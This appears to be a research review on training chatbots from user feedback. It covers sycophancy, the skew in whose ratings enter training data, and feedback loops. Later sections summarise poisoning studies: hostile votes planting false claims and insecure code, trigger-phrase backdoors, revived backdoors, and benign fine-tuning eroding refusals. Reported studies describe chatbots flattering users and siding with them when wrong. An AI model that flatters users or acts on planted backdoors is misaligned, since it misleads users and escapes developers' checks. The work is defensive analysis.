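An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning replies at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most commenters on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from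 their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations and one of the other experiments, the approving version also made people 13% more inclined to use the system again. But people who had talked to the approving chatbot about their own conflict were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger among people who imagined a conflict.

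Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval is attractive because it supports people's good opinion of themselves without requiring them to change. People also tend to find a system fairer when it decides in their favour. Many participants described the approving chatbot as objective or honest, so they don't seem to have recognised the flattery. They rated the same reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgment just as much as when they thought a person had.

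A weakness of the comparison is that neither version of the chatbot was neutral. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so the critical version was sometimes unfair, and users may have preferred the other version partly because they disliked unfair criticism. This objection is weaker for the imagined conflicts, where the critical reply matched the judgment of most human readers.

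The problem also extends beyond chatbots built for an experiment. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This doesn't prove that ratings caused the difference, because companies also train their models in many other ways.

### Rewards that limit the pull of ratings

Developers can reply that ratings are still useful if other measures limit their influence. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and Meta's classifier was very good at predicting which models people would like. On this view, ratings should be one reward among several, later outcomes should be used to correct first impressions, and checks before release should catch the remaining problems. The evidence for these safeguards varies widely.

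Meta's experiment tested the first of them. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the model lost little helpfulness and didn't start repeating goodbyes. But it still said "bye" more often, and safety violations rose despite the separate safety reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two rewards together. A pointless goodbye would then get no reward for any hearts it might attract. They left this for future work.

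A company also has to rebalance its rewards whenever one of them changes, because a weight for user ratings that was safe before may no longer be safe after the company adds a new signal or retrains the reward model. OpenAI's primary reward had kept sycophancy down until other changes, each of which looked fine separately, reduced that reward's influence.

Reward models trained for more than pleasing users may be less biased than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to score the answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer made little difference to how often the reply was disempowering. So this reward model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings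 seem to, but it didn't do much to prevent them either. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

Judging by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, a reward aimed directly at reducing sycophancy has worked best so far. Shapira and colleagues derive a related remedy, a penalty for agreement that changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Using it requires reliably recognising when the model agrees with a false belief, which is feasible for a wrong date or a mistaken sum but much harder for a user's account of an argument with their partner. The penalty also would not remove sycophancy the model already had before this stage of training.

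### Waiting for later outcomes

Han, Sharma, Cheng and their colleagues all recommend paying more attention to long-term effects, but none of them trained a model on a measure of those effects. Williams and colleagues tried rewards covering up to ten steps of a conversation, but training became too unstable to show whether the longer period reduced or increased manipulation.

The choice of outcome matters more than the delay. Companies can easily measure whether a user comes back, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval made people more inclined to return. Rewarding return visits could therefore strengthen the same habit as rewarding hearts. Han and colleagues also note that signals as distant as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

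It would be better to ask people later whether the advice worked or whether they regretted following it. Claude users who acted on advice and regretted it gave low ratings, which suggests that asking later would catch some harmful advice. It would do little about false beliefs, since people who still hold them would presumably say the conversation helped.

### Checks before release

An A/B test that measures approval can't detect that a model is too eager to please. In April 2025, OpenAI's test and its new reward both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on the test. Meta's classifier has the same limitation when a company uses it to approve releases. It can stop a version that people would like less, but it would let through one that people like for bad reasons. Han and colleagues recommend combining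 the classifier with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Tests for sycophancy need a standard that doesn't come from the user who receives the reply. Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgments of the same situation. In cases where readers agreed that the user was in the wrong, the 11 models still sided with the user 51% of the time on average. The judgments came from an online forum and may reflect its members' norms, although the results were similar when the researchers used judgments from paid participants. A company could run such a test on every new version of its model.

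The forecasts that OpenAI makes from real conversations before a release could also measure sycophancy if the grader were good enough. They would cover the personal conversations where people seem most likely to reward sycophancy.

An average over all conversations could still miss a model that treats a small group differently. To detect this, a company would have to compare replies to similar requests from different kinds of users and look closely at conversations that received unusually high ratings. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise open encouragement of harm in their training conversations, even though standard tests missed it, but the model was much less reliable at recognising subtle nudges. Outsiders can't easily run this check because it requires the company's training conversations.

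## Whose interactions enter the data

Ratings teach a model to please the people who give them, and those people are a small and unusual part of the public. An interaction becomes a rated training example only if someone could use the product, chose to use it, left training switched on, reacted to the reply, and wrote something that survived the developer's cleaning. For a group of users $g$, the chance of getting through is a product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

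$$\pi_g=P_g(\text{access})\times P_g(\text{use})\times P_g(\text{training on})\times P_g(\text{reaction})\times P_g(\text{kept})$$

Modest differences between groups compound quickly across the steps. A group that is 20% less likely than another to pass each of five steps ends up with about a third of the other group's representation, since $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. If no one in a group passes one of the steps, the group is missing altogether. Conversations that a developer uses only as prompts skip the reaction step, so they can come from a broader range of people than ratings do.

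### Who uses chatbots

The gender mix of ChatGPT's users has changed since the product launched in late 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated users' gender from their first names. In the first few months, about 80% of the active users whose names could be classified had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 the figure was 48%. Users with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), although users with typically masculine names still dominate in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

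Young adults send far more than their share of messages. Among people who had given their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages in Chatterji and colleagues' data, which left out anyone under 18. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share in the first quarter of 2026. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that the share from people over 35 had risen in almost every country within a year, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia.

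By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The prompts used to train InstructGPT were almost all in English, so a dataset only a few years old can come from a very different group of users than the current one.

A country can supply many conversations and still be badly underrepresented relative to its population. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. But in Anthropic's September 2025 index, which compares each country's use with its working-age population, India's use was 0.27 times the expected level, Nigeria's was 0.2 times and Singapore's was 4.6 times.

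People also use different chatbots for different things. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic. Only 4.2% of messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample concerned programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. Claude attracts more technical users. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users and found that roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of American workers. The respondents may not be typical of Claude's users, but Anthropic says these workers account for a similar share of Claude use.

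### Who leaves training switched on

The next step excludes most business customers. OpenAI does not train on the inputs or outputs of its business products or its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, unless the customer opts in. It may therefore train on a request to ChatGPT from someone at home who wants to tidy up an email, but normally not on data from an insurer's claims system built on the same model. OpenAI's published usage statistics have a similar gap. *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, covers only individual accounts, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

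Consumer conversations then have to substitute for records of work they may not resemble. In Anthropic's June report, when people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in Claude's chat or its Cowork product had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. This compares products, not types of customer, but a model trained mainly on the chat and Cowork conversations would learn to rely on guidance that Claude Code users seldom give.

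Individuals can also withdraw their data, under rules that depend partly on privacy law. ChatGPT users can switch training off or open a temporary chat, and a parent may control the setting on a linked teenager's account. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out, so their breakdown of topics roughly describes the conversations that OpenAI could train on. The breakdown can't show how people who opted out differ, and the description of the sample doesn't include how many there were. If people who handle confidential work opt out more often, the true share of work messages is higher than the study's estimate.

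If a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. People who opt out therefore appear in the data only when a reply pleased or annoyed them enough to rate it.

### Who reacts

An invented example shows what unequal reaction rates can do. Companion users, who treat a chatbot as a friend, make up 10% of its users and react to 1% of the messages they receive. Everyone else reacts to 0.05%. All users exchange the same number of messages. For every 100,000 messages, the developer gets:

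| | Companion users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Reactions | 100 | 45 |
| Share of all reactions | 69% | 31% |

A tenth of the users supply more than two-thirds of the feedback. The direction of the skew is realistic, since the heart reactions Meta trained on were concentrated in the categories Han and colleagues call AI bonding, recommendations and personal writing.

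Inferring feedback from users' next messages captures more users, but the results still vary by subject. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to detect satisfaction or dissatisfaction in users' follow-up messages to ChatGPT. Exchanges rated good outnumbered those rated bad by more than seven to one in self-expression, which includes small talk and role-play, but by only 2.7 to one in technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. ChatGPT may have been better at small talk, but a crashed program is also easier to notice than a mediocre chat.

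A developer can remove some of this difference by comparing only replies to the same prompt, as Meta did when it trained on the best of four. The model then can't earn reward just because a topic is popular. But the reward model still learned from the same users, so companion users' preferences may determine which of four answers about a spreadsheet scores highest.

Cleaning the data changes the mix again. Removing near-duplicates reduces the number of common requests, and a cap on prompts per user, like the one used for InstructGPT, keeps a few heavy users from dominating. Removing personal information probably affects conversations about health, money and family most, because those requests are hard to make without personal details.

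### What weighting can and cannot repair

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observation in proportion to how unlikely it was to appear. If $S$ is the set of messages with a reaction, $y_i$ is what reaction $i$ shows, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that such a message gets a reaction, the weighted average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S} 1/\pi_i}$$

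In the example, a companion user's reaction gets a weight of $1/0.01=100$ and anyone else's gets $1/0.0005=2{,}000$. The 100 reactions from companion users then represent 10,000 messages and the other 45 represent 90,000, which restores the 10% to 90% split.

The effect on a design decision can be large. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the reaction favours a chatty style and 0 if it favours a brief one, and let 80% of companion users' reactions and 30% of everyone else's favour chattiness. Unweighted, 64% of the reactions do. The weighted figure is

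$$\hat\mu=\frac{100\times 0.8\times 100+45\times 0.3\times 2{,}000}{100\times 100+45\times 2{,}000}=0.35$$

so the developer who ignores the weights would pick the style that most users don't want.

After this correction, 45 reactions carry 90 percent of the weight, so a few careless clicks can change the result. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the 145 weighted reactions carry about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones.

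Weighting also assumes that within each group, people who react hold the same views as people who don't. But ordinary users who like chatty replies might be twice as likely to click as those who prefer brief ones. If so, a 30% preference for chatty replies among their reactions would correspond to only about 18% of the group. The weights wouldn't correct for this because they depend on a user's group, not on their opinion.

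Weighting can't correct for people who have no chance of appearing in the data, because they contribute no $y_i$ to either sum for a weight to multiply. If such people make up a fifth of those the developer wants to serve, the true share in favour of chattiness could be anywhere from 28%, if none of them want it, to 48%, if they all do. A million more reactions from existing users wouldn't narrow that range. Training has the same limit. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that no algorithm can guarantee good results for a group that almost never appears in the sample.

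### Does a skewed sample mean worse service?

People who are missing from the data don't necessarily get a worse product, because a correction from one group, such as fixing a wrong date, helps everyone. They are more likely to get a worse product when groups need different things and the training procedure optimizes only for the average.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this with an autocomplete system. They trained simple next-word models on about 366,000 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They then paid 1,000 people to retype tweets with one of the systems and asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would develop. Under ordinary training, which minimises average error, the median satisfaction of the African-American English group was 3.7 out of 5 and about 70% stayed.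 A method that gave more weight to badly predicted text raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority.

This is evidence that training for the average can serve a minority poorly, but the experiment differed greatly from training a modern chatbot. Participants typed assigned tweets regardless of their own dialect, and the models used only pairs of words. The imbalance was in the text, not in ratings. A large model's pretraining data includes many dialects, which may make up for their absence from later training data. How far it does so is an open question, according to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). To isolate the effect of skewed feedback, a developer would have to train several versions of the same chatbot on ratings from different mixes of users, then measure how well each version served each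 group.

### How each update changes the next dataset

The population of users also changes, because a product's behaviour affects who keeps using it. On Meta AI, people whose share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with disappointed users leaving.

A product can appear to improve when dissatisfied users leave. If a chatbot has 1,000 users, 800 of them satisfied, and 100 of the dissatisfied ones leave, satisfaction rises from 80% to 89% even though the replies are no better. The data for the next round of training also contains fewer complaints from the users who left.

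Hashimoto and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $\nu_k$ the share who stay and $b_k$ the number of newcomers, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu_k+b_k$$

If a group gains $b_k$ newcomers each month and retains a constant fraction $\nu_k$ of its users, it settles at $b_k/(1-\nu_k)$ users. Two groups that each gain 1,000 newcomers a month, one with 90% retention and the other with 80%, settle at 10,000 and 5,000. The second group ends up with half the first group's presence in the data, even though equal numbers from each try the product. If the retrained model then serves the smaller group worse, that group's retention falls further.

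In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance gave one group slightly less data, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the group with less data had almost vanished from the sample. Whether this happens depends on how much improving the model for one group worsens it for the other, and on how strongly quality affects people's decision to stay. A large chatbot that can recognise what kind of user it is talking to may face a milder trade-off between groups than the simulation's linear classifier.

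Training can also reward a system for changing its audience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a simulated news recommender that tried to predict which articles people would click. It could succeed by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable readers. Showing a reader an article made readers of the same type more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in it, and increased their interest in similar articles. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

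Krueger and colleagues had built this drift into the simulation and asked whether the training method would make it worse. They ran 20 recommenders in parallel and every ten steps replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection improved accuracy, but it also made the audience change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, it produced larger changes in the audience than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the recommenders between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the audience it had shaped. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

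AI companies make a similar selection when they try several versions of a model on users and keep the one with the best figures. If the figures cover only people who are still active, a version that drives away its critics has an advantage, even if nobody intends this.

Other models of the process reach the same result. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a new user replaces each one who leaves and is more likely to come from the currently larger group. Those who remain are unusually interested in the content, so they no longer represent even their own group. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform where two groups start out nearly equal in size, but one can shrink to a small fraction of users. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds in a theoretical analysis that the gap between groups can keep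 growing even when the system has to satisfy a common fairness rule in every round. All of these models assume that poorly served people leave, so they show the loop's eventual effect but not how quickly it would occur in a real chatbot.

Users who stay may adapt instead. Someone who gets poor answers in Yoruba may switch to English. In the logs, that person will then look like a satisfied English speaker, and demand for Yoruba will look lower. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Anthropic's Economic Index of March 2026 found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after the analysis controlled for task, model, country and use case. The longer-term users may have learned how to ask, or users who kept failing may have left before six months. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more ChatGPT messages per day six months after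 signing up than at the start, so a random sample of messages leans towards people for whom the product already works.

### Changing who gets asked

A developer can choose whom to ask by recruiting a panel. PRISM, a public research dataset, collected ratings of chatbot conversations from people in many countries and linked them to survey answers about the participants and what they wanted from AI. A panel can include people who don't use the product or would never click a feedback button such as a heart. Reweighting the feedback of existing users cannot add these people. But everyone on a panel was willing to join a study, and they may have little at stake in the answers. Panels are also small compared with live traffic, so they are better suited to checking a reward model than to supplying all its data.

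Quotas set how much each group contributes, but someone still has to choose the groups and decide whether the data should represent current users, the whole population or people the product might affect. A quota that balanced occupations could also leave the mix of tasks badly skewed. In Anthropic's June survey, 23% of respondents were managers, yet management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions.

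Hashimoto and colleagues' method, distributionally robust optimization, avoids naming groups. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\eta$ is a threshold. Examples below the threshold don't count, and the square gives bad failures extra weight. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 3 counts 16 times as much as a loss of 1.5. The developer only needs a lower bound on the size of the smallest group worth protecting. In the two-group simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for both. Its weakness is that nonsense and deliberate sabotage also produce high losses, and the method can't tell them from a neglected minority.

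Testing each group separately is less ambitious and more dependable. The developer has to sample small groups deliberately, because a group with 1% of the traffic supplies only 100 conversations in a random test of 10,000, which gives its success rate a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations, the margin is about 3 points. The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to. OpenAI doesn't ask ChatGPT users for their gender, and its gender statistics, which are based on first names, omit countries where it can't classify at least half of active users, so testing by gender would fail in those countries.

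Personalization reduces the need for one default that suits everybody. A model that has learned each user's preferences, as in Jin and colleagues' work with personas, can give concise replies to some users and expansive ones to others. It learns these preferences from past conversations, however, so personalization helps newcomers least and cannot help someone who left after the first bad answer. Information about users also let the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments single out those who would reward harmful advice.

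A company can account for people who leave by tracking everyone who tried a version and including those who left in its results. In the example of the 1,000 users, satisfaction would then stay at 80% after the 100 users left. The company could also pay some of those who left to try the next version, since their complaints no longer appear in its logs.

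## Hostile feedback and the weakening of refusals

Any product that learns from its users is vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately supplies training data or feedback that makes the model behave badly. Safeguards can also weaken without an attacker. Further training on harmless conversations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and users' reactions tend to have the same effect.

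### Changing a model with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change a model for everyone. The attacker could write prompts and vote on replies but could not write the replies, so they had to get the model to produce the unwanted reply some of the time, then vote for it and against the correct one. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In most experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile.

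The attack was meant to plant three kinds of change in the model. After training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. It chose false financial news, such as a stock market crash that never happened, about 81% of the time, up from 34%. In programming questions, it chose code that skips a security check on internet connections 53% of the time. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

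For the financial news, 100 hostile votes were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false reports 73% of the time when the training data also contained 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues think the number of hostile votes matters more than their share of the data. In their view, hostile votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to cancel their effect.

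The results were weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news, even with as many as 2,000 hostile votes. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claims. The attack apparently works best when it strengthens something the model already tends to do. Its effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, the model chose the false description of the animal in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but the DPO effects are much smaller.

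The attacker's access was realistic, but the rest of the setup was less realistic. The researchers simulated the logs and used a public dataset in place of other users' feedback. They confirmed that GPT-5 would produce the unwanted replies often enough for an attacker to vote on them, but they did not train GPT-5. A company would normally clean its data before training. InstructGPT's filter for near-duplicates would probably have removed many of the hostile prompts, because they followed a few templates. But its cap of 200 prompts per user would have allowed all 200 hostile prompts.

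Using votes to train a reward model gives a company some further protection. KTO directly raises the probability of the reply that received the vote, whereas a reward model can reinforce a false claim, such as one about the invented animal's habits, only if the chatbot makes that claim during reinforcement learning.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is unclear what Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own.

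A chatbot can repeat a remark without learning anything. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability", but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what it was. Tay is good evidence that people will organise to abuse a public chatbot, but poor evidence that they can change a model's parameters through feedback.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

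An attack on pretraining can also succeed with a small number of examples, and that number is nearly the same across model sizes, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

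A backdoor is a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed to install the backdoor.

These results may not carry over to user feedback. The researchers wrote the poisoned text themselves, while someone who can only vote is limited to rating what the model produces. Ordinary documents also contain nothing that contradicts a rare trigger phrase, but other users may well correct a false claim about the stock market. Training after pretraining can also weaken what the attacker planted, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

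Later work suggests that many planted behaviours fade. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) made models favour one company over a competitor by adding biased comments to the pretraining data. After instruction training on clean data, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

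However, a behaviour that has faded can return. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 90 examples, or 2% of those that taught models to refuse, to plant a backdoor that made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing a trigger. Reinforcement learning with a clean reward model cut this rate to nearly zero. Corrupting 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model had no meaningful effect by itself, but combining the two attacks revived the backdoor. An attacker could use both routes against a company that trains its model to imitate users' chats and trains a reward model on their votes. Testing each stage separately could make both look safe.

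### How harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody is attacking it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of harmful test requests that received replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

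More recent open models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 versions of eight chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but a version fine-tuned on 1,600 Alpaca examples began planning the robbery.

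The type of data made a large difference. With LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Dolly, another set of general instructions, did so in 18 of the 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems weakened them by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Everyday chat logs resemble Alpaca more than exam questions, so training on them is probably riskier, but neither Cao and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues trained on real users' conversations.

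The method and amount of training matter too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and measured how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful requests:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
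| Qwen2.5 7B, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all of Llama's parameters on 100 examples also cut its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 69% to 55%. A company probably wouldn't release a model damaged that badly. Qwen is more worrying because its MMLU score fell by less than five points while most of its refusals disappeared.

Removing suspicious examples doesn't stop training from weakening refusals. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the model resembled that of openly harmful data. Even after training on only the 100 least similar examples, each version of Llama gave unsafe replies to more than half of the harmful requests.

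All these models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters in the two 2026 studies. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest commercial models are equally fragile. Losing some refusals is also welcome, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can reduce these refusals.

### Why refusals are so fragile

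Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models that had become more compliant still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but this information had less influence at the point where the model starts to answer. They trained simple classifiers on the original models' internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers were at least 97.7% accurate in every version. Just before the reply began, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that had become more compliant.

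A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so this result alone can't explain the behaviour. Guo and colleagues intervened directly by copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its lost preference for words of refusal over words of compliance. This is limited evidence, because the final layer's activations almost directly determine the next word. Better evidence comes from how easily refusals return. Starting the reply with an apology cut one Llama version's rate of unsafe replies from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. If fine-tuning had erased the model's information about what is harmful, refusals would be unlikely to return so easily.

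### How users add pressure

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals as a side effect, but training on user feedback can penalise them directly. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from WildChat, each labelled according to the user's next message. Users sometimes complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a request, so the refusal was labelled as a poor reply. The researchers used a language model to find and correct about 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of the data.

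With the correction, which used only a few labels, the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without it. But the correction also made the model much more likely to favour unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests, the share of cases where it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97% to 72%.

This is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, where refusals made up less than 3% of replies and most complaints followed poor answers. Complaints about refusals can be a tiny share of all feedback and still make up most of the feedback from which a reward model learns about refusing. Praise for improper answers adds to the bias, as does a heart classifier that marks down justified refusals.

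Rewarding return visits would have the same problem. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared cases where the same model refused one request and answered a nearly identical one. For about half the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The rest showed no clear effect. One model appeared to gain from refusing because persistent users kept retrying the request. Counting those retries as engagement would reward the model for frustrating users.

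Better-worded refusals might reduce the pressure from hostile feedback. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) likewise found that people viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. A chatbot that explains its refusals should therefore receive fewer complaints to be trained on.

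### Caps and anomaly detection

The simplest defence against hostile votes is to limit how many each account can cast. If an attack needs $n$ votes and each account can cast $k$, the attacker needs at least $n/k$ accounts. An attack that needs 200 votes takes one account under a cap of 200 and 20 accounts under a cap of 10. This makes an attack harder but doesn't stop someone who can easily create many accounts.

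Capping how much feedback each user contributes may do little harm to a reward model's quality. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many people. A company with plenty of feedback could therefore discard much of what its heaviest users supply and end up with a better reward model.

Some users can still have more influence than others when everyone contributes the same amount of feedback. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) kept the number of judgments per person and per item fixed and changed only who judged what, using past judgments to predict people's answers. In one test on chatbot safety, the share of replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points. In three others it rose by between 5 and 9 points, though one of those increases could be due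 to chance. Every judgment was honest, so a cap on users would not have helped. The risk comes from whoever controls which users a product asks for feedback.

Anomaly detection looks for suspicious votes instead of limiting everyone. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each piece of feedback changes a reward model, which can help identify biased raters. Hundreds of votes for the same odd claim should stand out in such an analysis. But *Hail to the Thief* (2025), on training shared among many computers, warns that a filter for unusual rewards would also discard the rare successes a model needs early in training. Filters for toxic language would miss a plausible stock market report. Checking popular code for known security flaws would defend more directly against one of the attacks by Hillel and colleagues.

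### Safety data and safety rewards

Developers can partly protect refusals by including examples of them in training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, its rate of the most harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 safety examples mixed into the data, the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

Guo and colleagues had much better results when they added the safety examples after the harmless training. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe replies to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough to restore refusals after training on 5,000. The order of training may explain part of the difference from the earlier result, but the models and tests also differed. The repair usually had little effect on other abilities, though one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Their general benchmarks would not show whether the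 repaired models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

The next round of harmless training could undo such a quick repair, so a company that retrains every few hours would have to include safety examples in every round. Safety examples also protect mainly against the kinds of harm they cover. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, they did little to stop a chatbot from encouraging drug use.

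With a separate safety reward, users control only part of the training signal. The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues support this approach, since training with clean preference data suppressed the planted backdoor. But the safety reward has to outweigh the others. Meta's model had a safety reward, and its safety violations still rose when the company added a reward for hearts.

### Testing the finished model

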